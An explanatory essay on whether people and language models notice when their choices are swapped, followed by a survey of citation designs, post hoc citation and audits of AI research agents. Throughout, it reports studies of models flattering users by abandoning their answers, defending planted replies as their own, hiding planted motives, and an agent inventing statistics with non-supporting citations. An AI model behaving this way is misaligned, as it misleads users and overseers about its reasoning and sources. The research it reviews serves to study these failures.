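Developers often train models on people's judgments of which of two AI answers is better. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people making these judgments notice when their choice is swapped. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of these ten pages showed the answer the person had rejected.

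People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Wu also had language models sort the reasons by which answer each one described, with a manual check afterwards.

| What the person wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said this wasn't the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
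| Too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu counts a reason as true confabulation only if it described the swapped-in answer, and 42 reasons did. For example, one person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The person praised this answer for its "specific and accurate information".

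The people who described the answer they had really chosen may have been giving their true reasons. Wu suggests that they had some memory of their choice but did not realize that the answer had changed. They may also have written down why they made the choice without reading the new page closely.

Nine people who had never objected to a swap described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, which fits the earlier evidence that people often notice swaps and say nothing. Wu argues that this makes no difference to companies collecting ratings, because the record is wrong whether someone fails to notice or fails to object. But it does matter for deciding how many of the reasons were confabulated.

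The swaps may also have been easy to accept because many pairs were close. Participants agreed with the existing ratings of the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A calm mistake about what the model chose

Wu then gave 200 pairs of answers to fifteen models. Each model chose an answer and explained why. If the model had chosen B, for example, the user replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made A stronger. The model's own choice and reasons were still in its context.

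Nine of the models accepted the false description in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. When a model accepted it, its explanation could closely resemble a person's. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose response B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user said the model had preferred A, it praised A as "focused, clear, and relevant".

In a second version, Wu restricted the model's first reply to a choice with no reasons. Acceptance of false descriptions rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance fell in one model, and six models still caught nearly every false description.

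In the abstract, Wu makes the stronger claim that models detect the mistake through shallow text matching, not "genuine self-monitoring", and that acceptance rises to over 50% when the reasons are missing. That describes DeepSeek-R1 but not the six models that did equally well with or without the reasons. Wu acknowledges in the main text that these six seem to do something more robust, such as rereading the two answers.

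Text matching doesn't fully explain DeepSeek-R1's result either. The letter it had chosen was still in its context, which was enough to show that the user was wrong. Perhaps the model is less likely to praise response A after a paragraph criticizing it, whereas a single letter is easy to overlook. The model might also assume that the user is correcting a slip. Wu's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

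Wu reports that the models accepted the mistake more often when their first preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human rating of the pair, and a model could strongly prefer an answer that a human rater rejected.

### Asking a model to reconsider

In a separate condition, the user correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. A coding error spoiled this condition for two of the fifteen models. The other thirteen had a median acceptance rate of 91.4%.

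Changing a preference when a user disagrees is a different kind of failure from defending a swapped choice, because the model doesn't have to say anything false about what it chose before. Many of the models that abandoned their earlier choice could evidently find it, since they had corrected the user's mistake almost every time in the calm version.

Researchers call this tendency to defer to users sycophancy. Some deference is reasonable when two answers are about equally good and the user has a clear favourite. But most of the models switched nearly every time, even though the user gave only an opinion and no argument.

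### Answers credited to the model

Models also hold on to answers more firmly when the conversation presents those answers as their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. The second time, they showed the model either its first answer or "xx" in its place. They also included advice attributed to a fictitious model or left the advice blank.

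The table shows how often Gemma's final answer differed from its first, averaged over the different kinds of advice.

| Version | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Invented cities, with all latitudes in the context | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Real cities, first answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Gemma was much more likely to keep an answer that appeared in its context, but only if the prompt described the answer as Gemma's own. The version with invented cities rules out one simple explanation, that a model favors any text in its context over facts it has to recall, because that version put the facts in the context too.

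Gemma never changed an answer it could see when the advice was blank, but it gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with it. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as probability theory would justify, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, report a similar "ownership bias". Models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own than when a user supplied it.

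Kumaran and colleagues also ran a test closer to the card trick. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task it could do almost perfectly, and replaced its recorded answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. So it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although some of those trials included advice. Its corrections don't show that it noticed the swap, because it could have solved the problem again.

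### Planted opinions

A question with no correct answer is a better test, since the model can't detect the swap by spotting an error. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they would choose indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. Then they fabricated an earlier reply from the model that argued for the other option, and had the user ask for one final answer.

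Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference about a third of the time. Afterwards, the researchers told it that someone might have tampered with its side of the conversation and asked whether all of it was genuine. Claude identified the planted reply in only 9% of cases, though it never mistook a real reply for a planted one. In 28% of cases, it returned to its usual preference but then said the planted reply was its own.

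The 9% matches the share of swaps that people reported to Wu, but the two figures measure different things. The people objected without prompting, while the researchers told Claude that a swap was possible and asked about it. In another of Wang and colleagues' tests, models asked only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that an earlier reply had been replaced.

Identifying a planted reply and returning to the usual preference also seem to depend on different things. When another model had reworded the planted text, Claude's odds of identifying it were nearly five times as high, but it was no more likely to return to its usual answer. That depended on whether the text argued against its preference. Claude seems to recognize foreign text partly by its style, but it can return to its usual answer just by answering the question again, without noticing the change.

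### "Did you mean to say that?"

The Anthropic paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments on whether a model's judgement about its own words depends on what was happening inside it earlier. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When the user then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the models typically answered that it was an accident.

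Lindsey next added the pattern of internal activity for "bread" while Claude Opus 4.1 was processing the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The model then became more likely to say it had meant the word. In one example, it made up a reason for thinking of bread, then called that explanation strange and backed away from it. In another, it gave a plausible explanation and stood by it.

This is good evidence that the model was using its earlier activity, because adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern only after the inserted reply. If the model's judgment had depended only on how well the word fitted the visible text, the timing shouldn't have mattered.

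The experiment also differs from the card trick because Lindsey changed both the word and the internal trace of what the model had been about to say, while Johansson and colleagues changed the card but left the person's memory alone. Somebody with a false memory of pointing at the dark-haired woman would have good grounds for accepting her photograph. Similarly, Opus 4.1's claim that it meant to say "bread" was wrong but matched the evidence available to it, so only the reason it gave for saying the word was confabulated.

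Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and write about it, then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they replaced the stored activity for the original request with activity from a request to describe haggis, the model could wrongly report that its own freely chosen answer came from someone else. The same replacement stopped the model from detecting an opening about haggis that the researchers really had inserted. The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to compare the text with a stored intention when it reports. The first test covered only eight topics, and the second only five.

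This ability is unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey added a concept to the internal activity of Opus 4.1 and asked whether it detected an inserted thought. At the best settings, the model detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test on large open models. These models often detected that something unusual had happened but couldn't identify the concept, and tended to name common, concrete things instead. Similarly, a person could sense that the photograph in their hand is wrong without remembering the face they chose.

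### Remembering and rereading

In the card trick, the person is holding the face they rejected and has to remember the one they chose. Most of Wu's model trials were easier, because both answers and the model's choice were still in its context. In an equivalent human test, the interviewer would leave both photographs on the table, next to the person's written explanation of their choice, and then name the wrong photograph as the one they chose. Most people would probably object. The low acceptance rates of the best nine models therefore don't show that these models know their own preferences better than people do.

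Deleting a model's first answer doesn't make the test equivalent to the human one either. A person who has forgotten which face they chose may still have some impression of it, but the model retains nothing of the deleted answer and can only choose again. Llama's stored intention is a partial exception, but it came from processing the question, which was still in the conversation. It reflects the answer the model was inclined to give, not a memory of having given it.

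The models that accepted Wu's false description in up to a third of trials are in some ways more puzzling than the people. Poor memory can't explain why they defended the other answer, because they had an exact record.

### Politeness and training

People may accept a swap to avoid an awkward exchange with the experimenter. As far as anyone can tell, a model has no comparable reason to fear embarrassment, but its training can produce similar behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, because raters may favour answers that agree with them. They also note that simple deference doesn't fit their results, since Gemma overreacted to disagreement but not to support.

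The distinction between failing to notice and failing to object applies to models too. When a model accepts a user's false statement that it preferred response A, it may have misread the conversation, or the user's statement may have influenced it more than the record of its real choice did. Grassi and colleagues had to interview people afterwards to find out which had happened. With a model, researchers can copy the conversation up to the false statement and replace that statement with a neutral question about which response the model chose. If the model answers correctly in the copy, its acceptance in the original looks more like a failure to object than a failure to notice. Wu didn't run this test, so the acceptance rates could include both kinds of failure.

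However, models don't always answer direct questions honestly. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, researchers planted reasons for leaving famous names such as Einstein off lists. How often a model disclosed the planted reason depended on the model and on how respectable the reason was. Qwen3-235B disclosed a plausible reason 71% of the time, but one that expressed hatred of humans only 18% of the time. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 14% and 1%. People might also be less likely to disclose an embarrassing motive, but the experiment can't establish that the models did this for a similar reason.

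### What makes a choice the model's own

A choice can be swapped only if one was made. Wang and colleagues prepared 1,527 questions, and the eight models they studied each answered between 346 and 673 of them consistently, or 23% to 44%. For the rest, the wording could change the answer, or the model didn't give a definite one. The test was strict, though. People in the 2013 face experiment chose the same face again 93.3% of the time when nobody had swapped it, and at that rate only about two-thirds of their choices would stay the same across six repetitions.

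When a person chooses a photograph, there is usually no doubt about who pointed at it. For a model, "its own answer" could mean at least three things: text that its weights produced, text that appears in its part of the conversation, or text that matches what it was about to write. These are normally the same text, but the experiments separate them. Gemma treated an answer differently because of a sentence stating whose it was. Position also mattered when researchers planted reasons for omitting a famous name. The model attributed an instruction to the user when it appeared in the user's message, but continued with "I should avoid Lincoln" when it appeared in the model's reasoning.

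Some evidence suggests a deeper kind of ownership. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that each of five models predicted the next word more confidently when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. In Llama, this difference appeared only after the training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. But a model can predict its own text more confidently without identifying itself as the author.

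A model that defends a planted reply may be reasonably inferring from the conversation that it wrote the reply, because almost everything in its part of the transcript is its own work and it has limited means of checking. The person holding the wrong card also assumes that the card they receive is the one they pointed to, which is nearly always true. This may be the closest similarity between the two cases.

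### Confabulation or hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether to call these errors hallucinations or confabulations, and some use both words. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) uses the common term "hallucination" for a made-up source, then describes such an answer as "essentially a confabulation".

"Confabulation" arguably describes the behaviour better than "hallucination". In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, whereas a model that invents a reference is filling a gap with something plausible, as Henry did when he explained his four children. "Confabulation" also covers answers that are true but have no proper basis, so it can apply to post hoc citations that are correct. By contrast, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) defines a hallucinated fact as one that contradicts verifiable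 information about the world. Under that definition, an accurate citation to a document the model never used isn't a hallucination.

The argument against using the term "confabulation" for models is that it implies a mind. In Bortolotti's account, confabulators sincerely believe what they say, and nobody has shown that a model that praises response A believes it preferred A. The term may also suggest a failed memory, but a model that invents a reference may never have had the memory. "Hallucination" has a similar problem, since it implies experience, but it has become a technical label that people can apply by checking whether a statement is false. To apply "confabulation", they would have to check whether the statement had a proper basis, which is much harder.

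An example from *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) shows how "hallucination" and "confabulation" can differ in meaning. A model had timetable data with a departure every 60 minutes, but it answered that departures were every 20 to 30 minutes and then listed an extra departure that wasn't in the data. The extra departure is a hallucination because it is false. Calling it a confabulation means also claiming that the model produced it to support the answer it had already given. The researchers say only that this is possible.

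Lindsey offers a way to test that kind of claim without settling what a model believes. A report about an internal state is grounded if it would change when the state changed. If a model says it is a language model because it was trained to say so, its report is accurate but ungrounded. A correct explanation is also ungrounded if it would have been the same whatever had produced the answer. "Confabulation" is a reasonable name for ungrounded reports if it means only that they don't depend on the state they describe, while "hallucination" is clearer for false statements.

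## Which system designs tie a citation to the source that was used?

Developers can decide what a model reads before it writes a sentence, at what point it chooses a citation, and whether the model or ordinary software supplies the quoted text. These decisions can prevent some bad citations and make others less likely. But the model can still draw on what it learned in training, so none of the designs below can guarantee that an answer came from the document it cites.

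An example from Cohere's documentation helps compare these designs. The question is where the tallest penguins live. One document states that emperor penguins are the tallest, and another states that they live only in Antarctica. A model can combine the two documents to answer, but it could probably answer without them.

### Answering first and finding sources later

The design that leaves the most room for post hoc citation has three steps:

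1. The model answers from memory that the tallest penguins are emperor penguins, which live only in Antarctica.
2. Software splits the answer into claims and searches for text that resembles each one.
3. The software, or another model, attaches the best match to each claim.

Every citation in this design is post hoc, because the model hadn't read any documents when it wrote the answer. If it had answered "Patagonia", the search might have found a page about the penguins that do live there, and the reader would have seen a wrong answer with a link that looked relevant. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 18% of published methods that cite outside documents look for them after writing the answer, while 58% retrieve them first.

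Some systems let the model read documents before it answers but still add the citations afterward. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (2025) describes a lead model that sends other models to search the web and combines their findings. When the research is finished, a separate CitationAgent goes through the documents and the report to find places for citations. The documents may well have shaped the report, but the CitationAgent has to match finished text to documents, and the best match isn't necessarily the page the lead model relied on.

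### Citing while writing

In the usual RAG design, software retrieves documents, numbers them and places them in the context. The model then adds citation markers as it writes. In Cohere's sample output, the model cites one of two penguin documents for the species and the other for Antarctica.

This lets the documents influence the answer, but the model can still write "Antarctica" from memory and cite the document that contains the word.

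The survey also describes newer systems in which the model decides when to retrieve sources as it writes the answer. These systems don't remove the problem either, because a model that is already likely to write "Antarctica" can search for pages about penguins in Antarctica.

### Choosing quotes before writing

*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reverses the usual order by making the model choose its evidence before it writes. For the penguin question, it would work roughly like this:

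1. The model selects the words "Emperor penguins are the tallest" and "Emperor penguins only live in Antarctica".
2. It decides which quotes to use in each sentence.
3. It writes each sentence from the quotes assigned to it.

The system already knows which quotes it supplied for each sentence, so it doesn't need to choose a citation afterwards. The short quotes also cut the time people needed to check facts by almost 50%. In a later comparison, *LAQuer* (2025) found that this method's citations averaged only 36 characters of source text per sentence.

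However, the model can still rely on memory when it selects the quotes. Suppose a third document wrongly states that emperor penguins live only in Greenland. If the model's memory favors Antarctica, it may ignore this document and select a quote that fits. The reader can't tell whether the model got its answer from the quote or picked the quote to match an answer it already had. Similarly, a manager who has already decided to hire Tim could read both applications and underline only the parts about Tim's experience.

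The model can also rely on memory when it writes the sentence. Researchers could test for this by changing "Antarctica" to "Greenland" in the selected quote before the model starts writing. If the model still writes "Antarctica", it isn't following the quote. If it writes "Greenland", the quote influenced the sentence, but the test wouldn't show why the model selected that quote.

### Letting software copy the source

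Models sometimes misquote documents or invent reference details. Developers can prevent this by having the model choose a source and having software control the text the reader sees.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tied each citation to its source by restricting which tokens a model could write. After each claim, the model had to give a document's identifier and a quotation from it. While the model wrote the quotation, software blocked any token that would depart from the document. For example, if the document said "Emperor penguins only live in Antarctica", a model that had written "Emperor penguins only live in" could continue only with "Antarctica". If the model couldn't complete a valid citation, it started again, up to three times.

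The quotation is therefore always real. But the model writes the claim first, so it can answer from memory and then look for a quotation that fits. In this respect, the design leaves about as much room for post-rationalization as ordinary markers do. Developers could keep the guarantee of real quotations and also have the model choose them before it writes the claim.

Anthropic's citation feature for developers also uses software to copy the exact text of the sentences that the model cites. In an earlier version of its documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that citations would contain valid pointers to the supplied documents. In the November 2026 version, Anthropic warns developers to check that each value they extract has a citation, because it doesn't guarantee one. The software developer Simon Willison compares the feature to "deterministic quoting", Matt Yeung's term for copying quotations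 without letting the model alter them.

Szeider applied the same idea to whole references. The model searches DBLP, a database of computer science publications, selects a record, and passes its identifier to software. The software then fetches the entry and writes it to a file, so the text never passes through the model. Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague descriptions of papers, such as a "hybrid algorithm paper" by Sun from 2024, and averaged the results of three runs.

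| Method | Reference completely correct | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 28.2% | 18.6% |
| DBLP search, model writes the reference | 47.1% | 15.1% |
| DBLP search, software copies the reference | 82.7% | 15.7% |

Copying references from DBLP eliminated errors in the details but not in the choice of paper. The text of each reference depends on its source, so if DBLP corrects an author's name, the next copy will include the correction. But the experiment didn't test whether the papers supported any claims or whether the model had used them.

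### Comparing the designs

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared systems that cite while writing with systems that add citations to a finished draft in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. They used four collections of questions or claims and mostly the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Correctness combines how many of the citations were right with how many of the expected citations the system found. Coverage is the share of expected citations that appeared in the answer. The table shows the results they highlight.

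| Collection | Citing while writing: coverage / correctness | Citing afterwards: coverage / correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% / 21% | 75% / 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% / 12% | 78% / 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% / 27% | 99% / 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% / 94% | 74% / 75% |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for most high-stakes uses. Two experts who reviewed samples of the answers also favoured this method. They found that the sources backed every claim in 78% of answers cited afterwards, compared with 69% of answers cited during writing.

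The figures for FEVER don't seem consistent, though. As the researchers define correctness, a system that scores 94% must find at least 89% of the expected citations, yet they report coverage of only 27%. Perhaps they calculated correctness only for answers that contained a citation, in which case a system could score well by citing rarely. The ALCE comparison also used two different advanced methods, so their other features may explain part of the difference. Retrieval had a large effect too, raising the correctness of citing while writing on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

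Yeginbergen and colleagues compared more designs. In what they call the "posthoc" version of their own system, the model writes a claim and a quotation together, and if it misquotes the document, software replaces the quotation with the most similar text from that document. This differs from the answer-first system they also tested, which wrote an answer and then searched the documents already retrieved for that question.

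The table shows their results for Gemma 3 12B. In each pair, the first number is the score for citing the right documents and the second is the score for finding the right passages within them. Both scores are out of 100 and are high only if a system finds most of the right sources and cites few wrong ones.

| Design | ASQA (general) | BioASQ (medical) | ExpertQA (32 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then search | 93.7 / 75.1 | 47.4 / 16.8 | 82.5 / 32.7 |
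| Inline quotes, instructions only | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Inline quotes, software repairs them | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |
| Inline quotes, software restricts tokens | 39.4 / 30.0 | 38.9 / 20.8 | 56.1 / 27.3 |

The answer-first system did best on ASQA and ExpertQA. ASQA averaged only 1.61 documents per question, so there were few wrong documents to choose from. On BioASQ, which had five per question, the same system was worst at finding the right passage.

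Repairing quotations found the right passages more often than restricting tokens did, for both Gemma and a smaller Qwen model. Restricting every token may be too strict when a model has chosen the right passage but gets one word of it wrong. When the format was enforced on ASQA, about 40% of attempts to write a valid citation failed, and the system then replied that it couldn't answer from the documents.

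The model's choice of document may also depend on position. In BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of the five documents. The search may have put the best documents first, but the models may also have favoured the earlier positions themselves, as the shoppers favoured stockings on the right.

Both studies measured correctness, although Yeginbergen and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" to mean that the quotation supports the claim. Neither study changed or removed a document to see whether the answer changed. Their tests require only that a system find support for its claims, so they favour one that searches for support after it has answered.

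### Rewarding citations in training

A developer can also keep the same system design and train the model to cite better. Khan and Bhuyan propose building the planting probe into training, which would not require a judge model, but the proposal is untested.

Researchers have tested several other rewards for search agents, but these mostly check whether the sources fit the answer. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a judge model scores how much of the reasoning the cited documents support. An agent could otherwise get a high score by citing every document it retrieved, so the judge also subtracts up to one point for irrelevant citations. The score for supporting evidence and the score for the answer are weighted three to two.

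To reward the right step in a search, *STAMP* (2026) uses a checker to identify the cited documents that support parts of the answer. Software then credits the search or page visit that first found each one. *SOAR* (2026) asks the agent to declare which source its evidence came from, and rewards the agent if the declaration matches the evidence it gathered.

As with the reward Zhang and colleagues tested, an agent that already knew where emperor penguins live could do well on all three by finding a page that agrees and citing only that page. *STAMP* could even reward the search that found the page. *Beyond Correctness* rewards reasoning that follows from the retrieved text and a final answer that matches the reasoning, but an agent could still justify an answer it already had by writing reasoning that fits a document.

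Zhou and colleagues came closer to training a model to credit the sources that caused its answer. They taught Qwen3-8B to credit a source only if removing it would have changed the answer. But if Qwen read the answer "Antarctica" in a document and could also have remembered it without the document, this training would teach it not to credit the document.

### What companies document

Companies that sell these systems describe where citations appear in an answer more clearly than how the model chose them. Google says in its documentation for answers based on web searches that each citation links a segment of the answer to a web address. OpenAI describes similar links in its documentation as marking where in the response the sources "were used". An app can use these positions to display a link beside the right words, but they can't show that the model used the page to write those words.

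Cohere adds citations after the whole answer by default. It also offers a faster mode that adds them along the way, but warns that these citations are slightly less relevant. A developer who wants the most relevant citations therefore has a reason to keep the default, even though it may make it easier for the model to cite a source it didn't use.

xAI lets developers turn off citations within the text and still receive a list of the sources that its model encountered while searching. This list is more like a log than a set of citations. It can show that the system found a page, but it may also include pages that had no effect on the answer.

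Anthropic promises that its citation feature will cite only documents and locations that the developer supplied. In Anthropic's announcement of the feature, a customer called Endex reported that problems with invented sources and formatting had fallen from 10% to zero. But a real quotation can still fail to support a claim, or support a claim that the model drew from memory rather than from the quoted source.

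### Audits of search assistants and research agents

Independent audits show that citations often don't even support the statements they are attached to. *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined public systems including Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and versions of ChatGPT, both as search assistants and as research agents that write long reports. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, and many statements had no support in any source the system listed.

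Other measurements are more favourable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 demanding research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. But in its own tests, commercial models and research agents made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. The paper argues that tests of whether sources support claims overestimate reliability when they assume that every address is real.

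These percentages are hard to compare because audits measure different things. Some measure precision, the share of citations that support the claims beside them, while others measure recall, the share of claims that have the support they need. A system that makes ten claims and adds one good citation has perfect precision but only 10% recall.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured recall on 20 research tasks for the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In each system, some agents search the web and condense what they find, others write notes, and an orchestrator puts together the final report.

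The researchers traced each mistake to its origin by working backwards from the report and comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. Most of these were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on a note that had none. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. TrajectoryKit had a more serious problem, because its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for overall quality.

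The exact shares are uncertain. When people classified 50 sentences from AI-Q by hand, they agreed with the automated method on 76% of them. The method also only tests whether an agent's input supports its output, so it can't detect when a sentence came from the agent's memory and happened to agree with its notes.

AI-Q seems to make errors partly because its agents pass along summaries instead of the original text. In a sample of sentences from its research notes, 70.8% contained a mistake, compared with 3.8% of extracts from single web pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator these extracts in place of the notes, so that it wrote from text closer to the sources. They tested this on 50 tasks, along with a separate instruction to the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

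| Version of AI-Q | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change noticeably affected the quality of the reports. The gains in recall are only slightly larger than the margin of error on each figure (about 3 to 4 points), so they could be due to chance. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the supporting passage and the reliability of the source. Even checking the whole chain wouldn't show whether the system had used the passage to write the claim.

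## Is a citation found after the answer still worth anything?

A citation found after the answer can still help show that the answer is right, even though it can't show where the answer came from. Suppose a model answers, without searching, that emperor penguins live only in Antarctica, and a search then finds a reliable reference book that supports this. The reader has a good reason to believe the claim, but that reason is weaker the more easily the same search would have found support for a wrong answer.

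### Reaching a belief and justifying it

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone reached an idea from what justifies it. Hans Reichenbach gave this distinction its best-known form in 1938, calling the two the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and pictured a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence for the ring, which chemists accept because later experiments supported it.

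The same argument holds for post hoc citations. A document about where emperor penguins live supports the model's answer on that question equally well whether the model read it before answering, after answering, or not at all.

A source found after the answer can, in one respect, be better evidence than one the model copied from. A copied answer is only as reliable as the document it came from. If the model answers from memory and a document then agrees, there are two sources that could contain different mistakes. But this only helps if they are independent, and the model may have learned the fact from that same document or from websites that copied it.

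The case against post hoc citation is that support is too easy to find. Someone who already has an answer tends to search for that answer, and the web contains pages that agree with many false claims. A document that the model reads before answering can also correct a mistake, whereas a search for a citation afterward usually leaves the mistake in place.

### How much a citation should raise confidence

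Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time, and a search finds support for 95% of the right ones. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers for which it also finds support. The probability that an answer with a citation is right is

P(right | support found) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × *f*)

The table applies this to 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong.

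| Wrong answers that get support (*f*) | Right answers with a citation | Wrong answers with a citation | Chance that a cited answer is right | Chance that an uncited answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 665 | 30 | 96% | 11% |
| 40% | 665 | 120 | 85% | 16% |
| 95% | 665 | 285 | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, the search finds support for right and wrong answers equally often, so a citation leaves the reader's confidence at its initial 70%. In the first two rows, a failed search is more informative than a successful one. A system that always attaches the closest match, however poor, hides those failures from the reader.

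Repeated searching also makes support less meaningful. If each search has an independent 10% chance of finding support for a wrong answer, five searches have a 41% chance of finding it at least once. A system that keeps searching until something fits can therefore go from the first row of the table to roughly the second.

The value of *f* also depends on what counts as support. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct. ChatGPT wrote an explanation every time, and only three contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT claimed that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population, then gave the figures as about 213 million out of 430 million. Given the same prompts, the search engine Perplexity supplied five to ten sources with each response. The sources were real, relevant,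 and mostly accurate.

If any relevant link counts as support, *f* was 100% for these questions. But because the sources were mostly accurate, someone who read them could often have discovered that the answer was wrong. A post hoc citation is worth much more if a person or a separate program has compared the passage with the claim, and more still if they also looked for sources that contradict the claim.

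### How often scholars' references support their claims

Scholars also attach references that don't support what they wrote. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical publications with the sources cited for them. They estimate that 16.9% of about 32,000 claims misrepresented the source, and 8.0% did so seriously. In one serious case, authors stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor case, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

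The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. Jergas and Baethge put it at 25.4% in 2015. Most of the apparent fall since then comes from a change in how they count claims. When they applied the new method to the studies from 2015, they got 17.0%.

Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement, although raters in these studies usually agreed. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Many of the studies counted citing a review article instead of the original research as an error, though a claim cited that way may well be true. Still, the estimate implies that about 83% of claims have accurate references, which is similar to some of the better results for AI research agents. This comparison is rough because the audits of AI systems covered other subjects and judged support differently.

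Long before language models, Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, warned readers that reference numbers may be "no more than the trappings of credibility". *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with the passage containing his warning.

### Citing without reading

An accurate reference doesn't prove that the author read the source. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to estimate how many authors read the sources they cite by looking at misprints in citations. If many papers give the same wrong page number for an article, most of their authors probably copied it from one another.

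"Read Before You Cite!" examined 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper and found 196 with misprints. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times, so at least 151 authors must have repeated someone else's mistake. If the other 45 all read the paper, then 23% of the authors whose citations had misprints (45/196) had read it.

Some of those 45 could have made a new mistake while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. Each new author finds the paper in someone else's reference list, reads the original with probability *R*, and otherwise copies the reference. Either way, there is a small chance of a new misprint. With *N* citations, *T* misprints and *D* different misprints, the model gives

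*R* = (*D* / *T*) × (*N* − *T*) / (*N* − *D*) = (45 / 196) × (4,104 / 4,255) ≈ 0.22

A more careful version gave 0.17, and they settled on about 20%.

They underestimate the chance that two authors will accidentally make the same one-digit mistake in a four-digit page number. They put it at 1 in 10,000, but only about 36 numbers differ from the right one by a single digit. Even so, coincidence can hardly explain a misprint that appeared 78 times.

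A more serious objection is that people can read a paper and still copy the reference. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that a reader could just as easily have typed the reference from the original, and that anyone who used a wrong page number to find the paper would have noticed the error. That reply is weaker now that software supplies most references. The sixteen papers with the same wrong title probably got it from a website's citation button, so a shared mistake doesn't necessarily mean that nobody read the source.

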